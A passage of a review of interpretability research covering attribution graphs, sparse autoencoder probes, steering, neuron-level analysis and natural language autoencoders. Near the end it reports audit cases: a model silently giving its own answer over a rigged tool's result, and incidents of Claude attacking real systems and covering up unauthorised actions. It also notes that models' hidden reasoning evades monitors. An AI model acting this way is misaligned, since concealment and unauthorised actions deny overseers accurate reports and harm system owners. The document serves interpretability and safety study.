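2. At every layer and token, add back the reconstruction error from this prompt as a constant. These constants are the error nodes.
3. Freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the factors that rescale the activations.

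With these parts fixed, the input to each latent is a sum of contributions. An earlier latent s contributes

(activation of s) × (weight from s to the target)

These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph. Prompt tokens and error nodes contribute in a similar way, and the graph ends at the model's scores for possible next tokens. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one stops there.

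Error nodes can make a graph useless. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a scrambled-text request for malware, which the model refused. Latents related to refusal were active just before the answer, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out what had activated those latents.

Because attention is frozen, the graphs also don't explain why the model attends where it does. In a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, the model chose "(B) 1945". The graph traced this answer to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step affects the answer by directing attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a way to explain attention patterns in terms of latents and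 add this information to the graphs.

### What an exact match shows

The substitute gives exactly the same output as the model on the prompt it was built for. But this would be true with any dictionary, or even with no latents at all, because the error nodes supply whatever the latents miss.

For example, suppose a sublayer squares its input, which is 3 on this prompt, so its output is 9. A latent that doubles the input gives 6, and the error node adds the missing 3. If the input then rises to 4, the sublayer gives 16, but the latent gives 8 and the error node still adds 3, for a total of 11. The substitute matches the sublayer on the original prompt, so the difference shows only when the input changes.

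Running the model without the error nodes is a harder test. For an 18-layer research model, the largest cross-layer transcoder led to the same top prediction as the original on about 50% of prompts. (The team had chosen prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident.)

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for the smallest Qwen3 model with transcoders in place, and concludes that transcoder quality can't explain why one type of circuit was missing from this model. This conclusion is too strong, because transcoders could reproduce every prediction and still split or merge features in a way that hides the circuit. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the general point that comparing outputs can't distinguish two mechanisms whose outputs are always the same.

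### Replacement and completeness scores

Since every substitute matches its model on the prompt, Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all paths from it to the output. They then calculate two scores:

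- **Replacement** is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt through latents, without ending at an error node.
- **Completeness** is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.

Suppose the output receives 0.6 of its input from latent A, 0.2 from latent B and 0.2 from an error node. A receives half of its input from the prompt and half from another error node, while B receives all of its input from the prompt. Then

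replacement = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.50

For completeness, the output has a weight of 1, and A and B are weighted by their influence:

| Node | Weight | Share of input not from error nodes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Latent A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Latent B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.8 | | 1.3 |

The completeness score is 1.3/1.8, or 0.72. It is higher than the replacement score because it counts the explained part of A's effect on the output, even though half of A's own input is unexplained.

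Ameisen and colleagues give scores for an example prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". They compare the cross-layer transcoder with per-layer ones, whose latents write only to their own layer:

| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two graphs have similar completeness but very different replacement scores, probably because the per-layer graph has longer paths. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If 80% of the influence survives each step in the cross-layer graph, about 60% survives the whole path (0.8^2.3). If 78% survives each step in the per-layer graph, about 40% survives the whole path (0.78^3.7). These estimates are close to the actual replacement scores, although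 the path lengths come from a different prompt.

Shorter paths are easier to read but may be less accurate. When the model had to name the country whose capital is Copenhagen, the per-layer graph had a path of seven Copenhagen latents in a row. The cross-layer graph reduced this path to latents at layer 1. The per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other. If the same reinforcement happens in the model, the cross-layer graph misrepresents how the model works, despite having a higher replacement score.

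The full graphs are too large to read, so researchers remove the least influential nodes and count them as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, and one with 55 nodes had 0.70. The published diagrams are even simpler, and Ameisen and colleagues don't score them because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the companion paper about Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues judged that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their detailed case studies are successes, so they don't represent what a researcher should expect from a new prompt.

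### Absorbed, split and mislabeled latents

Neither score depends on what the latents mean. A dictionary that reconstructed everything perfectly would score 1 on both measures even if every latent were polysemantic.

Absorption can remove a step from the graph, because attribution graphs normally show only active latents. In the earlier example from Gemma, a graph of how the model spells "short" would have no node for "starts with S", even if the reconstruction were perfect.

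Splitting has the opposite effect. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. The latents also became more specific as the dictionary grew. A single step can therefore appear as many nodes, with different ones on different prompts. It can also disappear when researchers simplify the graph. If they keep only nodes with more than 0.5% of the influence on the output, a step that accounts for 4% would stay if one latent represented it, but would be removed if it were split into ten latents with 0.4% each.

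To make the graphs readable, researchers group related latents into "supernodes", usually by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed. Manual grouping takes judgment. For example, in their graph of how the model recalls Michael Jordan's sport, the group for Jordan includes a latent that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on his name. Including it is reasonable for this prompt, which doesn't contain "synergy", but the group's label wouldn't fit the latent in general.

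*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates the grouping of latents and compares each intervention with one on random latents that come from the same layers but belong to none of the groups. If the random latents had as much effect, the groups would probably mean little.

Labels can also be wrong, even when the groups are sensible. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check every latent on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and they found that they had mislabeled several when they relied on ordinary text. For example, a latent that fires when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 had seemed to fire for any sum ending in 5. The wrong label makes an intermediate step look like the result. They expect such mistakes to be more common for topics like refusals, where nobody can list every case. The risk may be greatest for the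 most dominant latents, since these tend to have less clear meanings.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, describe a case where a missing latent led to a strange explanation. Over a 14-turn conversation, Qwen2.5 7B first refused requests, then complied, and finally repeated itself. The researchers built one graph from an SAE trained on the average activation over each turn, and it traced the repetition to latents for jailbreak attempts and nuclear weapons. An ordinary SAE had no latent for jailbreak attempts, so its graph traced the repetition to latents for "chemical compound names" and "JSON", and a reader could not tell from these labels that an important concept was missing.

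### Tests of predicted steps

A graph describes the substitute model, so researchers test the graph's predictions by changing latents in the original model. For 36 + 59, the graph shows one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the answer's size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for "ends in 6", the last-digit path weakened and the size estimate stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But suppressing the latents for "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6. The tests support separate paths, but the graph doesn't predict every answer.

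Some aspects of these tests make success more likely. The researchers often changed whole groups of latents, gave them negative values instead of setting them to zero, and chose the layers where the edit had the largest effect. An edit to latent A is also almost certain to have the predicted direct effect on latent B, because attention is frozen in these experiments and the edge from A to B measures nearly the same effect. The later effects, from B to C and on to the output, are therefore a better test.

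Over 20 prompts, the team found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one latent on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first latent from the model. They then made the same changes to the substitute model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the match got much worse over several layers. Short paths in a graph are therefore more reliable than long ones. The largest dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, although they had lower reconstruction error.

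Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, ran one of the better tests of a predicted intermediate step. They gave Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The circuit graphs contained latents for "accountant" that were active before the model output "a" or "an", and these latents activated others that promote the right article.

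They selected the planning latents for each prompt with a fixed rule. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had been wrong. Multiplying random active latents didn't help. When the team stopped the planning latents from affecting any other latents, the effects were much weaker, which is consistent with the graph, where they act partly through the article latents. The edits had almost no effect when the correct article was "a", so planning seems to matter mostly when the model has to choose the less common article.

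These results show that the latents are part of how the model chooses the article, but not that the graph is complete. Only a small share of the graph's influence on the output flowed through the planning latents, even when the model correctly chose "an".

### Graphs with fewer or no error nodes

Some newer graphs depend less on error nodes. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 0.61 and 0.80 in Anthropic's example. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from better transcoders, because the models and prompts were different and the library's scores are for low sparsity, which normally means more active latents.

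Lower reconstruction error doesn't necessarily mean less influence from error nodes. When Der and colleagues compared dictionaries on 300 conversations, the one with the highest replacement and completeness scores had a slightly larger error on individual tokens than the ordinary SAE (0.167 of the activation's squared length, compared with 0.162).

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, avoid error nodes by explaining only what changed in a base model's MLPs when it was trained to reason at length. They kept the base model's MLPs and used transcoders for the change, which took between 0.1 and 10 active latents per layer, compared with the 20 to 200 typical for whole activations. They then had this combined model write the responses they wanted to explain, so the graphs describe the model that produced the text and need no error nodes.

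However, the combined model's top prediction differed from the real reasoning model's on 9–14% of tokens, so the error remains, now as a difference between the two models. Hu and colleagues therefore checked one of their main findings on the real reasoning model. Suppressing the latents behind hesitation words such as "wait" shortened its responses and slightly reduced its accuracy.

A more direct solution is to build the graph from the model's own neurons, which leave nothing out of the MLP's computation. This had looked impractical because Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the verb preference. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons wrongly used the entries of the MLP's output vector instead of the neurons inside the MLP. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching to the inner neurons made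 the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method of estimating each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the preference, roughly the same as the number of SAE latents needed.

Arora and colleagues also reproduced the circuit from Dallas to Austin, which Lindsey and colleagues had found with a cross-layer transcoder in a different model. They traced 257 neurons, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups. Changing five of the groups altered the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the sixth group, "state", didn't alter the top answer.

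The agreement between the two methods is good evidence that the intermediate step is real, since the result doesn't depend on a particular dictionary. But neurons are often polysemantic, and labeling the groups still takes judgment. The "Dallas" group includes a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and the "say Austin" group includes one whose description is about words ending in "un".

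## Performance in detection, steering and auditing against other methods

An SAE could be useful even if its latents don't match the model's own features. Researchers who want to detect a concept, change a model's behavior or find out why it misbehaved can compare SAEs with other tools for the same job. When the SAE does worse, the cause may be reconstruction error, misleading labels or something unrelated to either.

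### Detection on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests detection on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. The paper compares two kinds of probe trained on Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text. Ordinary probes use the whole activation, while SAE probes use only the 16 or 128 latents from a Gemma Scope dictionary whose average values differ most between the "yes" and "no" examples. Each probe's score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so guessing gives 0.5.

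With enough SAEs, one will beat the ordinary probes on some dataset by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared two hypothetical practitioners who pick the best method for each task on validation data and then apply it to new test data. One had five ordinary methods, and the other also had SAE probes. When training data were plentiful, the practitioner with SAE probes chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average.

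SAEs should have a better chance when labels are scarce or unreliable, because a latent that already stands for the right concept needs few examples to identify it. The team tried training sets with as few as two examples, sets in which only 5% of examples belonged to one class, and sets with up to half of the labels flipped. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these settings. (With flipped labels, validation data can't identify the best method, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.)

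An earlier Anthropic study found SAE probes slightly ahead of ordinary probes. It used a single dataset and took each latent's highest value across all the tokens in a text instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues used highest values on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. But ordinary probes could also improve by using more tokens. After the team added a baseline probe that learns which tokens to weight most, SAE probes won on 8.7% of the datasets.

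### Why the SAE probes did worse

Peng and colleagues attribute the result to the information an SAE loses when it reconstructs an activation. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. A probe that uses 128 latents ignores all the others, so it would lack information even if the full reconstruction were perfect. Losing information also doesn't guarantee a worse linear probe, because an SAE's encoder is nonlinear and a latent could separate two classes that no linear probe on the activation can.

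In 2025, Smith and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a more direct test. They trained one linear probe to detect harmful requests from a model's original activations and another to detect them from the SAE's reconstructions. The probe on reconstructions did significantly worse on prompts unlike those in the training set. Both probes could use every dimension, so the drop comes from what the SAE left out or distorted. A probe on about 20 latents fitted the training data but also generalized worse, and further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

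Kantamneni and colleagues found a different cause for one of their failures. They trained probes on eight tasks and then changed the test data, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The SAE probes often performed worse than logistic regression on the changed data. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and a latent labeled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French text. The team translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent fired most strongly in English and not at all in French.

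This failure may not come from lost information, because the dictionary might have another latent for living rooms in French, which a probe trained on English examples would have had no reason to select. The latent is too narrow rather than polysemantic, like the latents that splitting produces, and its label would be accurate if it added "in English". The team also checked whether irrelevant latents were making the probes worse. They had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropped the least relevant ones. On the living-room task, this raised the AUC by only 0.024, much less than the translation had lowered it.

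Incorrect labels can't explain the poor scores, because the latents used in the probes were selected by their activations, not their descriptions. Incorrect labels would matter to someone searching a dictionary by description. For example, a search for "Italy" would have missed a latent that detected whether a place was in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, because its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

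SAE probes did better with a higher L0 and with more latents per probe, while dictionary width mattered little. The benefit of a higher L0 could come from lower reconstruction error or from less mixing of features, since *Sparse but Wrong* found that too low an L0 makes latents mix features. Across eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, probing scores showed a slight upward trend, too small to distinguish from chance.

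Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a dictionary of the model's true features might help a probe only a little, because logistic regression can find a useful direction from labeled examples without such a dictionary. If SAE probes do worse than logistic regression, that is therefore good evidence against using SAEs as detectors when labels are available, but weak evidence about whether SAE latents match the model's features.

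### Steering

The main comparison for steering is AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues (2025). A typical test asks a model "where should I visit today?" while a steering method tries to make it talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. As Peng and colleagues describe, a language model judges whether the response is fluent, answers the question and includes the concept. Each rating runs from 0 to 2, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response rated 0 on any of them scores 0.

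Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average, while steering with SAE latents scored 0.165. Fine-tuning the model on responses that contain the concept also scored higher than steering with SAE latents.

Lost information is unlikely to explain this gap, because researchers usually steer with a latent by adding its decoder direction to the original activation, which preserves the information that the reconstruction misses. Peng and colleagues offer a simpler reason for prompting's success, which improving the dictionary would not change. Developers train language models to follow instructions, and mentioning a bridge is an easy instruction to follow.

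The way researchers choose latents explains some of the rest. A label describes when a latent fires, but the effect of steering with it depends on its decoder direction and on how later layers respond. For example, a latent might fire on the word "bridge" because it helps the model predict the word "over". The label "bridge" would be accurate, but steering with the latent on another text would make the model write "over" more often.

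Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that SAE steering becomes competitive when researchers select the right latents, which suggests that the dictionaries already contained useful directions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 offers preliminary support for this idea, reporting that a latent's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behavior. Even with better selection, there is still a case for prompting, which doesn't require an SAE.

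SAEs have had mixed results on related tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a study in which switching off latents worked better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when there was little labeled data. In another study they cite, holding latents at fixed values was less effective than other methods at removing knowledge about bioweapons. Each study looked at a single case.

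### Discovery

Detection and steering both start from a concept that the researcher has already chosen. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful when the researcher is trying to find out which concept matters, for example when asking what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents while it adds two numbers. Logistic regression can't be trained to detect the right concept until somebody has thought of it, whereas an SAE provides a long list of candidates. The concept needn't be new to the researcher, who may understand surprise, for example, without having guessed that it predicts clicks.

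Their examples come from studies that applied SAEs to particular collections of text. On news headlines, the latents included ones for protests, economic inequality and how-to questions. On speeches in the US Congress, they included one for criticism of Congress for doing nothing. A researcher can then test which of these concepts predicts clicks or a speaker's party.

Polysemanticity and reconstruction error matter less when researchers use SAEs to generate hypotheses than when they use them as monitors. Suppose a latent labeled "surprise" predicts clicks but actually responds to both surprise and exclamation marks. The researcher can have people rate new headlines for surprise and check whether the ratings predict clicks. If they don't, the label was misleading, and the researcher discards one hypothesis. Reconstruction error may hide the concept that matters most, so finding nothing is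 poor evidence that there was nothing to find, but the concepts the researcher does find can still be real.

Kantamneni and colleagues give two examples of dataset problems they found through latents. In a dataset of human and AI-generated text, a latent with an AUC of 0.82 fired mostly on punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a period and the human texts in a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about AI writing. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another latent often fired, apparently wrongly, on sentences labeled "grammatical". Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with a quarter of the labels.

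In both cases, the team later used logistic regression to find the same problem. They conclude that SAEs offered no clear advantage, and an ordinary probe would indeed have been enough. But they had already found each problem using latents, so they knew what to look for with the probe. A fair test of discovery would give two groups of researchers the same dataset, give only one group the latents, and compare what they find.

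The grammar latent's performance is also less impressive than it sounds. It was right about the mislabeled sentences more often than either a probe with 128 latents or logistic regression. But all three had about the same accuracy over the whole test set, so the single latent must have done worse on the correctly labeled sentences.

Researchers at AI companies use latents similarly in audits, which look for unwanted behavior before a model's release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict.

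Another method had already led the auditors to suspect that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph built from SAE latents supported this. Latents for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem, and the model later attended more strongly to its own answer than to the tool's. Anthropic's June 2026 update also calls SAEs a valuable tool and introduces the turn-averaged version that Der and colleagues used to explain long conversations.

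### Neurons as units

If the two limits come from the dictionary, one solution is to do without a dictionary. The neurons inside an MLP sublayer already divide up its output exactly:

MLP output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and wᵢ is a fixed vector that the neuron writes to the residual stream. Some models also add a constant. Nothing is left over, so a description in terms of neurons has no reconstruction error at this step. Attention still needs its own explanation.

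However, almost every neuron has some activation on every token, so a readable explanation has to ignore the weak ones, which reintroduces reconstruction error. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 10 and 900 others have 0.1 each, all with perpendicular output vectors of length 1. The squared length of the output is 100 + 9 = 109, so keeping only the strong neuron leaves out about 8% of it. Unlike with an SAE, researchers can reduce this error to zero by including more neurons, without training anything.

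Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, measured how many neurons matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in models being understandable. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP sublayer consists of many small groups of neurons (experts), and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. If each doubling of training compute lowers the loss by 5%, as in the earlier illustration, that increase is like losing about a third of the compute. GPT-4 with an SAE at one layer performed like a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute, though the two models and tests are too different for a direct comparison.

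A November 2026 reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applies the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models.

 The share of neurons that a model needs on each token falls as models get larger, but the number rises:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
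| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

An explanation with 286,000 parts is too large for anyone to read. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku used about 235 latents per token, but it left a much larger error. The Goodfire figure also omits one expert that processes every token. inneratom-ai calculates that including this expert raises the share of active neurons the model keeps from 7.8% to about 18%.

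These numbers measure what a model needs to predict ordinary text. A single behavior can depend on far fewer neurons, such as the roughly 200 in the verb circuit that Arora and colleagues traced. So neurons may be practical units for explaining one answer, even if there are too many of them to explain the whole model.

### Whether neurons have one meaning

Analyzing neurons directly avoids reconstruction error, but it means working with whatever meanings training gave them, and researchers turned to SAEs because those meanings seemed hopelessly mixed. Tigges and colleagues think this view was too pessimistic. They sorted each neuron's strong activations into "modes" according to which parts of the model drive the neuron and which parts use its output. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others, although some were truly polysemantic.

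AI agents also experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge given a neuron's description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. As with SAE latents, an incomplete description can easily pass this test. A harder test used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the model repaired 73% as much of the damage from switching the neuron off as the best possible simulation could.

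In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata disputes the superposition account itself. He helped find the best-known example, in which the image model InceptionV1 seemed to spread its car feature into unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. He now writes that no later neuron reads that combination. Almost no neurons in the model's last layer were interpretable. When he trained versions with the same size and data but later improvements in architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He concludes that the old model's confusing neurons came from design flaws, not a shortage of neurons.

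Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron adds related meanings as it develops. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Knowing this history helps a researcher understand why the meanings are combined, but not which one applies when the neuron fires. A label such as "home repairs" would be wrong when the neuron fires on other words containing "iy".

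From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one at each sign, counts as two clean poles. He warns that the estimate depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one accepts as a single job. His neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

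The essay is better evidence about neurons than about superposition in general. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can be polysemantic for other reasons, so finding a different reason in one case doesn't show that models never overlap features. A large model also has far more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions, so the vectors that neurons write there can't all be perpendicular. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found contrary evidence in AlexNet, an early image model, where the directions along which activations vary most gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. Cammarata might reply that AlexNet has design flaws like those of InceptionV1. A test on a newer image model could check this.

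### What neurons write

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined polysemanticity by looking at a neuron's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both when the model answers a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John", although it looks polysemantic when judged by the texts that activate it.

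In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to know what a neuron does to the output, but it doesn't make firing a reliable sign of the topic. One neuron fires for both password cracking and questions about the Bible, so a monitor that used it to detect password cracking would also flag the Bible questions. The neuron's automatic description doesn't mention "John", which is what the two uses have in common.

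Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' outputs with the Jacobian lens, which links directions to words. The lens might miss effects that don't correspond to a word, such as a change in how the model parses a sentence. It is also somewhat noisy. Anthropic's October 2026 update reports that some text positions used to calculate it contribute very noisy values, and that an improved version discards most of them.

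*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models.

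Like SAE features, selected neurons do worse than trained probes at detection, even though neurons are read directly from the model and lose no information to reconstruction. At least part of the SAEs' disadvantage therefore seems to come from relying on a few ready-made units, whereas a probe can adjust its direction to fit the task.

### Activations as text

Natural language autoencoders give up fixed units altogether. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained two copies of a language model to work together. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a few paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair for a small squared error

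‖h − r(t)‖²

where h is the activation, t is the text and r(t) is the reconstruction. A description can therefore mention any concept that fits into words, and the reader doesn't need to label anything. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an introduction for general readers, gives this as the motive, explaining that the outputs of SAEs and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves".

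The objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. To make it readable, the team first trained the verbalizer on Claude's summaries of the passages the activations came from. After this step, the pair explained about 30–40% of the variance. The main training raised this to 60–80%, an FVU of 0.2 to 0.4. Many SAEs do at least as well, so the text leaves out a similar amount or more.

The score is also a poor guide to usefulness across models. The version for Claude Opus 4.6 explained less variance than those for two smaller models, but it did best on four of five tests of whether the text contained information that the researchers expected to find. (Differences between the models may account for some of this.)

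The two copies might have learned a code that human readers would miss. To check, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the relevant information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

A more serious problem is that the descriptions often contain false statements, and the rate stayed about the same throughout training. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too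 noisy to identify individual false claims.

An SAE can also mislead through a wrong label, but researchers can check the label against the texts on which the latent fires and correct it for every later use. When a description of a single activation contains a false sentence, they have no such collection of texts to check it against. They can check statements about the input against the input itself, but they have no equally direct way to check statements about what the model believes or intends, which are often the ones an auditor cares about.

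In the rigged calculator case, the descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out 491 in advance, and the graph of SAE latents supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception at the point where the model gave its answer. The team interpreted this as the model noticing the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive, because the references didn't appear earlier. The graph shows which answer the model relied on, but it doesn't settle whether the team's interpretation is correct.

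Other audit findings had firmer support. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. That language appeared in the descriptions long before the model switched to it, as though the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. The team therefore searched the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with responses still in the original language.

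Edits to the descriptions can also change what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", the team rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. At a suitable strength, this changed the rhyme about half the time. The descriptions therefore carry some information that the model uses, but editing them gives only imprecise control.

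### Changes of priority at two laboratories

Peng and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritized SAE research after the negative results of 2025. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues described a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from trying to reverse-engineer models to working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. They measure progress by results on those problems. As an example, they cite Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers steered the model to make it less aware that it was being tested.

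Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now favors work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Several of the reasons would be urgent even if SAEs worked perfectly. Anthropic needs to explain incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions it wasn't allowed to take. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch misbehavior by reading what they write. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example.

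Lindsey acknowledges that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense.
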